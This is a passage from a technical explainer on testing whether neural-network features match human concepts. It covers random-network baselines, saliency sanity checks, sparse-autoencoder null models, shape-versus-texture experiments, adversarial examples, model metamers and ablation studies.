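The rotation leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but it reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by the 80% mentioned earlier. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the size of the rotation. Bau and colleagues had taken as their default that rotation would not change this number, because an earlier study had reported no difference between single units and random mixtures of units.

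The test is convincing because it used the same photographs, the same 1,197 concepts and the same threshold for both layers, so none of these can explain the original layer's advantage. But about a fifth of the concepts still had a detector in the rotated layer, so a match between one unit and one concept could arise without any special alignment between them, particularly if a researcher searched many units to find it.

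How well units line up with concepts also depends on details of training. *Batch normalization*, which rescales a layer's activations during training, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. A network trained without dropout had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. This fits poorly with the argument that dropout discourages a network from giving a concept its own unit, although the dropout was in later layers than the one Bau and colleagues examined.

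Detectors for parts, such as wings, are rarer than detectors for whole objects. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that people could describe 194 units in AlexNet's fifth layer, 114 of them as responding to objects and only 16 as responding to parts. That network learned to recognize scenes, and one trained on birds might well have more units for parts. Still, a researcher who sees wings in a unit's pictures should consider whether the unit responds to the whole bird.

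### Units in untrained image networks

Units in an untrained image network multiply pixels by random weights, so each responds more strongly to some patterns than to others. Photographs of spread wings may differ from other bird photographs in contrast, colour or the amount of sky, and among 512 random units a few will probably respond to such a difference. An untrained network could therefore produce a modest AUC for wings.

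A closer match with annotated areas is harder to get without training. Bau and colleagues examined snapshots of a scene classifier and found that detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. At 256 images per step, that is about 2.6 million images, or slightly more than one pass through the collection. The architecture and the photographs alone were not enough to produce these detectors.

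The snapshots didn't show units turning from texture detectors into object detectors during training. Three more networks trained from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors, so the original count was not specific to one training run.

### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

Researchers use the random-network comparison to test heatmap methods themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized a network's weights and checked whether its heatmaps changed. They randomized the whole network at once, each layer on its own, and one layer after another until the entire network was random.

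They explain the idea with a tiny model, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. One explanation of its output is its sensitivity to each input, given by the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, so any change to the weights changes the explanation. But if a method gives the same heatmap for a trained network and a random one, the heatmap can't depend on what the network learned.

A companion test trains a second network on the same photographs with shuffled labels. This network can memorize its training images but can't learn what sparrows have in common. If heatmaps look the same for both networks, they don't show how the original network recognizes sparrows.

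According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of heatmap methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were insensitive to both the weights and the training data, although they had done well on other measures. A crisp outline of a wing from either method is therefore poor evidence that the classifier used the wing, because a random network might have produced much the same outline.

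Later work made the results for particular methods less clear. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends on how researchers randomize the weights and compare the heatmaps. For one method, a measure that compares the ranking of pixels fell to nearly zero once the last layer was randomized, and stayed there as the other layers were randomized too. Another similarity measure might not fall so abruptly. All the methods that don't alter the calculation of gradients, as Guided Backpropagation does, responded to the randomization.

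Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew where an accurate heatmap should fall. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images, as its heatmaps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked different for a random one. In an ordinary photograph of one bird, most of the edges belong to the bird, so heatmaps from a trained and a random network may both fall on it.

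When a method fails a check on ordinary photographs, a heatmap that covers the wing in one of them is not evidence that the network uses the wing. The method may still be useful elsewhere.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Some of the most detailed comparisons with random networks concern sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for interpretable directions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with autoencoders trained on copies of the same models with random weights.

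They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each feature, they showed a large language model passages that activate it and had the model write a description. The model then used the description to judge whether marked words in further passages really activated the feature. The score was the AUC of these judgements.

Heap and colleagues used three random copies of the model. In one, they replaced every set of weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model before any training. They also ran the trained model on meaningless input, giving each word a new random vector every time it occurred, to check that the scores could fall to chance.

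For the largest model, the scores with meaningless input were close to chance, but the random copies scored about as well as the trained model. Autoencoders trained on the random copies also rebuilt the activations about as accurately by some measures. The gap in scores between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues (2023) that the scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks. A good average score is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

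Researchers who use sparse autoencoders replied that the scoring method explains much of this. Many features of random models respond to one particular word, and "responds to the word *file*" is about the easiest description to write and to check. Heap and colleagues' own measurements support the reply. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activation over words:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

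Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word *i*. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as you would expect if later features were more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

Trained and random models thus contain different kinds of features, but the usual score does not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features. They cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

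A random network may yield describable features because the structure is already in the text. Suppose each input *x* is a mixture of a few active elements *z*, with *x* = *Dz* plus noise. A layer that multiplies the input by random weights *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z* plus noise, which is still a mixture of the same few elements. Recovering them with an autoencoder therefore gives information about the text, not the model. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks can make activations look sparser than their inputs. They leave open which explanation matters more.

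*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction and adds up the active ones to rebuild the original activations. One version fixed the encoder at random values and trained the rest, and another did the same with the decoder. A third let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

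Most of the tests used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at predicting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used features to edit the model's knowledge. Korznikov and colleagues say the partly random autoencoders match the trained ones. That slightly overstates the result, because the trained ones scored higher on two of the three measures and also reconstructed the activations better.

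The version with limited movement is also only partly random, because its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and a turn of 37 degrees can raise a direction's similarity with a useful target from that level to about 0.6. The versions with a completely fixed encoder or decoder are therefore the cleaner null models.

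The study shows that high scores are weak evidence that training the autoencoder found the right directions. It doesn't cast doubt on what the language model learned, because the activations came from a trained model throughout.

To be useful, a method that finds nothing in a random network must also find features where they exist. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data, mixing 3,200 known features into activations with 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, even though the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth type recovered 43%. If such a tool failed to find a wing direction, that would be poor evidence that the network has none.

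### Features that training produced but people don't use

If a unit thought to detect wings actually responds to feather texture, it will probably still score higher than every random network, because random weights are unlikely to produce such a specific response. It will also score higher than shuffled labels and checkpoints from before the network learned the texture, and higher than random rotations if training gave the texture its own unit.

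The researcher could get very small p-values from all these tests and still have the wrong label. If a wing unit and a feather-texture unit would each beat the random networks 95% of the time, then beating them gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two labels. Beating a random network is evidence that training produced the structure, but training can also produce features that people don't use.

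A more demanding null model would be a trained network that could learn the rival cues but not the concept. Bau and colleagues have an example, though they didn't set it up for this purpose. One of their networks learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs. Because it never received colour as input, it developed almost no units that detect colour but many that detect textures.

For the bird classifier, a researcher could cover the wings in all the training photographs, train 20 new networks on them, and then use ordinary photographs to search these networks for wing units. If the best unit scored as well as the original wing unit, the network wouldn't need a concept of wings to produce the original result. This test takes far more computation than randomizing weights, because each new network has to be trained. It could show that the original unit doesn't depend only on the sky or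 the plumage of the body, but it couldn't separate the shape of a wing from the texture of its feathers, because covering the wings hides both.

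## Experiments that separate the concept from rival cues

Testing whether a unit labelled "wing" actually responds to feather texture requires images for which the two explanations predict different responses, such as a feather boa or an outline drawing of a wing. Comparisons with random networks can't reveal this kind of mislabelling. Experiments with images that separate the two explanations therefore test the default hypothesis, that features are not human-like, more directly than further photographs or random networks do.

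Most published experiments of this kind record the label that a whole network gives. Researchers can test a single unit with the same images by recording its activation instead.

### When agreement is good evidence

Psychologists face the same problem when they test whether networks recognize objects as people do. A network has so many adjustable weights that it can solve a task in several ways, and it may give the same answers as people for different reasons. *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers often claim a similarity without a *severe test*, which is one that the claim would probably have failed if it were false.

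Bowers and colleagues draw on the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo's work on severe testing. The weak form of the severity requirement is that data aren't good evidence for a claim if the method had almost no chance of revealing the claim's flaws. In her January 2026 blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Mayo reports that Bowers and colleagues think many celebrated demonstrations of similarity between networks and people fail this requirement.

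In one of her examples, people and networks learn to sort labelled objects into categories that depend on how the parts are arranged, such as which part is above the other, without being told the rule. Both then do well on new objects with a familiar arrangement, but a learner could do that by recognizing the parts and ignoring their arrangement. To test for this, the experimenters keep the same parts and swap their positions, which changes how people classify the objects but not how the networks do.

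This result counts against the claim that the network sorts objects by how their parts are arranged. Researchers in the field call such results "negative", but Mayo prefers "falsifying", because a null result in statistics often means only that a test failed to find an effect. She also doubts that adjusting the network until its answers match people's would restore the original claim. The adjusted network might have learned some other cue that changes when the parts swap places.

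Bowers gives another example in a comment on Mayo's post. Centaur, a model of human behaviour published in *Nature*, predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models did in 159 of 160 experiments. Those comparisons used withheld data and didn't test the effect of changing the task. When Bowers and colleagues changed the materials in a memory task, Centaur could often recall 256 digits, while people manage about seven. *Nature* declined to publish their criticism, and the editor wrote that Centaur's creators had acknowledged that it was not a theory. With that answer, the editor defended Centaur as a predictor but gave up the claim that it remembers things as people do.

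Bowers also complains that reviewers and editors favour studies that find similarities between networks and people. He says conferences three times rejected a toolkit for testing networks on classic psychological experiments. He has a stake in this, but if he is right, the published findings of similarity are a biased sample of the results researchers obtained.

### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known attempt to separate two cues is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which tested whether convolutional networks recognize objects mainly by shape, as was commonly believed, or rely more on texture. In the first experiments, networks recognized black silhouettes and edge drawings, which have little or no texture, much less often than people did. But networks tend to do badly on any image unlike their training photographs, so the unfamiliar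 format could also explain this result.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images that looked more natural but contained conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. Style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another, let them combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 photographs of textures into 1,280 images in 16 categories. They used only source photographs that all four of their networks labelled correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture.

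Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The networks therefore weighed shape and texture differently from people on these images.

The training photographs partly explain the preference for texture. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70% of the time, so a network can do fairly well on ImageNet without learning the shapes of whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose shape over texture 81% of the time, so the preference for texture is not a fixed property of the architecture.

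### Problems with the conflicting images

Researchers have used these images as a standard test ever since, but two recent studies question what they measure. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the supposed textures also contain colours and pieces of outline. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the network receives much more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

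In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in such images. Agreement between participants was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't tell which texture an image contains, their preference for its shape is weak evidence of how they weigh two clear cues.

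The usual score also doesn't show how often a network recognizes either cue. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all their labels, the networks identified the shape in 4% of the conflicting images and the texture in 21%. With a restricted set of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages imply that the networks favoured shape about 16% of the time with all the labels and 40% with the restricted set, on the same images.

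### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when a cue is weakened, rather than putting cues in conflict. They cut each of 800 photographs, drawn from 16 categories, into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt overall shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserved most edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw the images for 0.2 seconds each and chose from a list of written category names, which avoided the problem with the icons.

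The table shows how much accuracy people and networks kept, relative to their accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a model trained to match photographs with captions.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
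| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape cues harmed the performance of the ResNet-50 with basic training far more than disrupting other cues did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. In the older experiment, reliance on local shape may have looked like a texture bias because the textures contained pieces of outline.

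The paper's comparison between cues is less secure than its title suggests. By its own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a set of test photographs, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape information. Some of the difference between the texture and shape results may therefore come from the shuffle being the stronger manipulation. Comparing people with networks on the same manipulation is safer, because they saw the same images. When texture was reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. That network was therefore much more sensitive than people to the loss of texture, though it may not rely on texture above all other cues.

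Kim and colleagues took another route and built separate images of shapes and textures that people could recognize clearly. Their collection has 6,000 source images in 20 categories. Half of the categories are easiest to recognize by shape, such as hourglasses, and half by texture, such as brain coral. For each cue, they measure a network's sensitivity by where the correct label comes in its ranking of all possible labels:

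Sensitivity = (1/*N*) × Σ 1/*rᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of images and *rᵢ* is the rank of the correct label for image *i*. If the correct labels for three images come first, second and tenth, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.53. A network's texture preference is its sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of its two sensitivities. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images.

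These images are clearer, but they no longer put the cues in conflict. The shape and texture scores also come from different categories, so a network could seem to prefer shape because it recognizes hourglasses more easily than brain coral. Kim and colleagues support their benchmark partly by showing that it gives the results they expected, such as a stronger preference for shape after training that encourages it. This is a reasonable first check, but it would make a surprising result hard to accept.

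### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

In tests of shape and texture, researchers must name the rival cue in advance, but they can use adversarial examples to study cues that nobody has named. An *adversarial example* is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network mislabels it. In a well-known case that Freiesleben describes, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda made a classifier label it a gibbon.

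Many researchers had regarded such errors as flaws in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the network is responding to real patterns that help it label ordinary photographs. For two classes coded as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, they call a feature *f* useful if it correlates with the correct label:

E[*y* × *f*(*x*)] > 0

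E is the average over images *x*. The feature is *robust* if the correlation stays positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every image. A useful feature that fails this condition is *non-robust*.

To test the idea, they took a training photograph, say of a dog, and chose another label, such as "cat". They altered the pixels slightly until a standard network labelled the photograph "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They kept "cat" as the altered photograph's label. After doing this for a whole collection of photographs, they trained a new network on the altered collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

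If the only useful cues in the images were the ones people use, the new network should have learned nothing useful. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, it classified 63.3% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original collection scored 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the new network reached 87.9%.

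A little information from visible features can leak into the random version, so a second version is more convincing. In it, the wrong label depended on the original class, so all dogs might be labelled "cat", for example. A network that learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs cats and do badly on the test. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet.

This is good evidence that photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but a network can use to classify them, so we can't presume that a network needs human concepts to be accurate. It doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on such patterns when visible cues are also available, or whether any particular unit responds to them. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods that force explanations to look sensible to people may hide these patterns, which applies to feature visualizations too.

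Later work disputes how alien the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. A slight change could then alter the network's response to the whiskers without making the cat look different to us. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that to be as useful as ordinary features, non-robust features would have to let networks learn good general representations from them alone, not just succeed at the labelling task for which they were extracted.

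Not every adversarial example exploits a predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher constructed some that don't, and that a network can't learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights. Fooling a network with invisible noise therefore shows that it differs from people in some way, but showing that it uses a hidden predictive feature requires a further experiment, such as training a new network on the altered images.

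### Images that only the network recognizes

Two physically different mixtures of light can look the same colour. Vision scientists call such pairs *metamers* and used them to work out that human colour vision depends on three types of sensor. A *model metamer* is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations at a chosen network layer matched those for a photograph, say of a bird. Later layers receive only that layer's output, so they responded as they would to the photograph, and the network gave both images the same label. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore, people should recognize a bird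 in the new image too.

Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the model gave it the same label as the photograph and the two images' activations matched much more closely than those of randomly chosen pairs of training images. This null distribution guards against the possibility that people failed to recognize a metamer because the matching had failed. The researchers tested ten vision models in two experiments, with 22 and 21 participants. Participants chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be correct about 6% of the time.

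People could recognize many metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell for later layers and came close to chance for the last layers. Many of the late images looked like noise. Models trained without labels gave similar results. Some changes to training or architecture made the images more recognizable, but in every model the late metamers remained much harder to recognize than photographs.

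This result rejects the hypothesis that the networks discard the same information as people. It also casts doubt on unit labels, because a unit in the matched layer must respond almost identically to the photograph and the noise-like image, even if nobody can see the named concept in the latter. The unit might still respond to that concept in real photographs, so the researcher could keep the label but limit it to photographs.

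Other networks often failed to recognize the metamers that people couldn't recognize. Feather and colleagues infer that some of what each network ignores is unique to that network. Ilyas and colleagues propose that different networks learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why the same adversarial changes fool them. Both could be right, since networks may share some hidden cues and still differ in what they ignore.

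*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) measures people's metamers directly. The method starts with a real photograph and changes it step by step in directions defined by a network's layers. Participants see the original and the altered version, then say which of the two a third image matches. A computer uses their answers to find how large a change must be before they notice it.

Kamao and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, a type of network whose metamers match people's relatively well. People were less sensitive to changes based on its early layers than to changes based on its late ones, which they take as a sign that the early layers match human vision less well. People can recognize a bird in an image and still see that it differs from the original, so this result is compatible with the earlier finding. But it weakens the assumption that early layers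 are always the most human-like part of a network. The changes involved statistics of texture across the image, so the result doesn't directly show whether a particular unit detects edges.

Brandon Carter and colleagues looked for small subsets of an image's pixels that were enough to keep a classifier confident in its label. If people can't identify the object from those pixels, the classifier doesn't need an object people can recognize to be confident. It may still use the object in a complete photograph, where several cues may each be sufficient.

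### Whether networks have become more like people

Wichmann and colleagues (2023), replying to Bowers, noted that some networks now matched or outperformed people on many kinds of distorted image, and that some favoured shape about as much as people do. They added that newer models' errors had become at least somewhat more like people's. They expected further progress and saw no convincing evidence that neural networks were in principle unable to solve the remaining problems.

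The later studies support them on shape and texture. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, CLIP came within about three percentage points of people under all four manipulations. Modern training raised a ResNet-50's retained accuracy from 28% to 62% when local shape was disrupted, but EfficientNet's newer design didn't help. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in every version they tested of OpenCLIP (an open model of the same kind as CLIP) and DINOv2 (which learned from images without labels). On the older images with conflicting shape and texture, only one of the three OpenCLIP models showed a clear preference either way.

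But similar drops in accuracy are a fairly weak test of similar processing, because CLIP and people could each lose a quarter of their accuracy by failing on different photographs. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms*, agree with Bowers that networks often rival human accuracy using strategies unlike people's, and report that the problem is getting worse as networks grow. Feather and colleagues' second experiment used models trained on larger collections of images, and people still couldn't recognize the metamers from these models' late layers.

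The gap has therefore narrowed on distorted images and on the use of shape and texture, at least for some networks. There is no comparable evidence that it has closed for metamers or for the relations between parts. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and others, 2023) said that current networks accounted for almost no findings in psychology. But a classifier could fail as a model of the human mind and still have a few units that respond to human concepts.

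### Objections to artificial images

A network trained on photographs has never had to label a cat with elephant skin. Freiesleben and König argue that for most purposes we want to know how a model behaves on the kinds of input it is qualified to handle. This is a serious objection to using such images as evidence of how the network labels ordinary photographs. It matters less for an auditor, who may need to know about failures on unusual inputs. Freiesleben describes a small printed patch that makes classifiers label almost anything beside it a toaster, and such a patch could appear in front of a camera in everyday use.

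Researchers can partly check whether the unfamiliar format causes the failure. Besides giving a cat an elephant's skin, they could use the same software to give it another cat's fur. If the network also fails on that image, the processing is a likely cause. They can also look for natural exceptions, such as hairless cats, which separate shape from fur without any editing.

People also respond weakly to some adversarial changes, so there is no sharp boundary between the patterns people use and those they don't. A pattern that slightly influences a hurried guess is hardly a concept, but researchers should measure its effect on people before calling it non-human-like. They can then compare how strongly people and the network respond, which is more informative than assuming that people don't respond at all.

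People and networks may also share concepts even if they use one cue differently. Freiesleben suggests that networks often fail to learn which cues should take priority. If something in a panda's texture suggests a gibbon, for example, the panda's very different shape should outweigh it. A network could represent both properties but weigh them badly. In the study by Burgert and colleagues, disrupting local shape impaired recognition the most in both people and networks, though by very different amounts. The experiments on whole networks therefore can't establish which concept a particular unit responds to, so each unit labelled with a concept needs its own test.

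### How to choose rival cues

The first step is to list what tends to accompany the concept in the images that suggested the label. In Freiesleben's example, a researcher looks for a "basketball" direction using a collection of images in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The direction may then represent orange. It could also represent a round outline, a pebbled surface, a wooden floor or players' hands.

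The images' subject matter can suggest which rival cues to test first. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape, while those trained on medical images depended more on colour and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture. Researchers can also look for candidates in the network's mistakes, adversarial examples and metamers, which may reveal a cue nobody would have thought to list.

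The next step is to collect images in which the concept and each rival occur separately. For "basketball" and "orange", this takes four groups, all showing round objects of similar size against similar backgrounds. Suppose the average activations along the supposed basketball direction are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Basketballs | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Other round objects | 1.7 | 0.5 |

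Changing the colour from blue to orange raises the activation by 1.2 in both rows, while changing another round object into a basketball raises it by only 0.3 in both columns. The direction may respond slightly to basketballs, but "orange" is a much better name for it. Photographs of orange basketballs alone, which average 2.0, would have supported "orange" and "basketball" equally well.

These four groups can't rule out a response to round outlines, because every object in them is round. The researcher could test that cue with close-ups of a blue basketball's surface, which show neither the outline nor the usual colour. Every other plausible rival cue needs a similar comparison, and the label has to pass all of them under the rule for combined null hypotheses.

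The cues should also be about equally easy to recognize. Before putting two cues in conflict, a researcher can show each one separately to people and check how often they identify it. If an editing method is supposed to remove a cue, the researcher should measure how much of that cue remains and how much the method damages the other cues. Otherwise the network may appear to rely more on one cue only because the editing damaged it less.

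Finally, people should see the same images as the network, for a fixed time and with the same set of possible answers. Written answers are safer than icons, and a "not clear" option keeps guesses from being mistaken for preferences. If people don't recognize the close-ups as basketballs, a weak activation isn't evidence against the label. If nearly everyone recognizes them and the activation stays as low as for other blue objects, the researcher should reject the label "basketball" for those images, or restrict it to basketballs with a visible outline and test it again on new photographs.

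## Interventions: does the classifier decide by the feature

Suppose a unit in a bird classifier responds to wings with or without feathers and ignores feather boas, so "wing" is clearly the right name for it. The classifier might still decide by something else. It picks the class with the highest score, so the unit affects the label only if it raises some scores more than others. If an active wing unit adds three points to the score for every bird, it has no influence on which bird the classifier names. The later layers might also give the unit almost no weight, or use it only when another unit is active.

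Recording a unit's activations can't show whether the classifier uses the unit to decide, because that depends on the later layers. To test what Freiesleben calls the unit's functional role, a researcher has to change its activation and see what happens to the output.

### Removing, adding and swapping activations

In *ablation*, the simplest intervention, the researcher fixes the unit's activation at zero, or at its average, for every image and measures how much accuracy falls. This shows whether accuracy depends on the unit when the rest of the network is working normally. To ablate a direction **v** of length 1, the researcher subtracts the part of the layer's activations **a** that lies along it, leaving **a** − (**v** · **a**)**v**.

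Whether a unit is set to zero or to its average activation can matter a great deal. If its activation is between 8 and 10 for every photograph, the later layers have never received a zero from it, and accuracy could fall for that reason alone. Fixing the unit at 9 removes only its information about the particular image. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise the same concern about deletion in general. Setting something to zero may leave part of a concept in place or damage other concepts. It may also produce activations unlike those of any real image, for which the network's behaviour is unpredictable.

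Adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations tests whether strengthening the feature is enough to change the output. A researcher could add the wing direction while the classifier processes a photograph of a bird with hidden wings, then check whether the scores change as they would if the wings were visible. The amount added should be within the range that real photographs produce.

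The third intervention, *activation patching*, replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores one component's activation during this run, then inserts it while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

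For the bird classifier, the two inputs could be photographs of the same eagle, one with its wings spread and one with them folded. Swapping the chosen unit's value between them measures how much of the difference between the two outputs passes through that unit. The inserted value is one the unit takes on a real photograph, but its combination with the other activations may be new. The result is weaker evidence about the role of wings the more the photographs differ in other ways.

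### What to compare the effect with

Almost any change to a network alters its output a little, so the effect of an intervention means little without a baseline. Suppose removing the wing unit lowers accuracy on birds with spread wings by four percentage points. The researcher then removes 100 randomly chosen units from the same layer, one at a time, and finds that 30 of them lower accuracy by at least as much. By the same formula as for random networks, the p-value is 31/101, or about 0.31, so the wing unit's effect is not unusual.

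For a fair comparison, the random units should have similar activation levels to the tested unit, because setting a unit to zero usually does more damage if it is active on every photograph than if it is rarely active. Random directions should have the same length as the wing direction, and the researcher should add the same amount of each.

Removing a feather-texture unit could also reduce the classifier's performance more than removing random units, so the researcher still needs to check that performance drops mainly on images of birds with visible wings.

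### Removing single units from image classifiers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues followed up Network Dissection with this kind of experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They removed units one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet or on photographs of 365 kinds of scene, then measured overall accuracy and accuracy on each class.

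One unit in the scene-trained AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" class by 50 points, and accuracy also fell for fountains and hot springs. Removing a single unit from any of the three plotted layers never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half of the units in the fifth layer, it lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

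The worst of 365 classes will look bad partly by chance. Suppose removing a unit changes the outcome for 10 of a class's 200 test photographs, and each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss. One class will typically gain or lose about 1.6 percentage points, but the worst of 365 classes will lose nearly 5. Zhou and colleagues therefore needed a baseline, and used the random rotations from Network Dissection. Removing a random direction generally hurt its worst-affected class less than removing a unit did. The two differed much less in their effect on overall accuracy.

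They also removed several units one by one, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, averaged over all classes, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

Freiesleben finds the results of this study unconvincing, citing an average loss of about 8% per class and an extreme of 50%. The study reports the 50%, for waterfalls, but its text contains no average of 8%. That figure may be an average over each unit's worst class. It can't be a single unit's average loss across all classes, because every class has the same number of test photographs, so that average equals the overall loss of less than one point.

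Freiesleben also infers that removing all 37 of ResNet's "airplane" units would probably reduce its ability to recognize airplanes only slightly. The experiment with successive removals makes this less certain, since removing ten well-chosen units was enough to severely impair AlexNet's recognition of many classes. But Zhou and colleagues chose those ten for the damage their removal caused, not for their labels. Removing the 37 units together and comparing the damage with that from removing 37 other units would test the labels directly.

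Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's overlap scores with the labelled concepts, which of the 365 classes removing the unit would harm most. It was right 39% of the time for two networks it had not been trained on. Predictions based only on how strongly the unit responded to each class were right 38% of the time. This is some evidence that what a unit responds to is related to its part in the classification, but describing units by human concepts added almost nothing to the predictions.

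### Whether selective units matter more

The formula for a unit's *class selectivity*, for a given class, is

selectivity = (average for the class − average for the others) / (average for the class + average for the others)

A unit that averages 3 for waterfalls and 1 for other scenes has a selectivity of 0.5. If it responded only to waterfalls, its selectivity would be 1.

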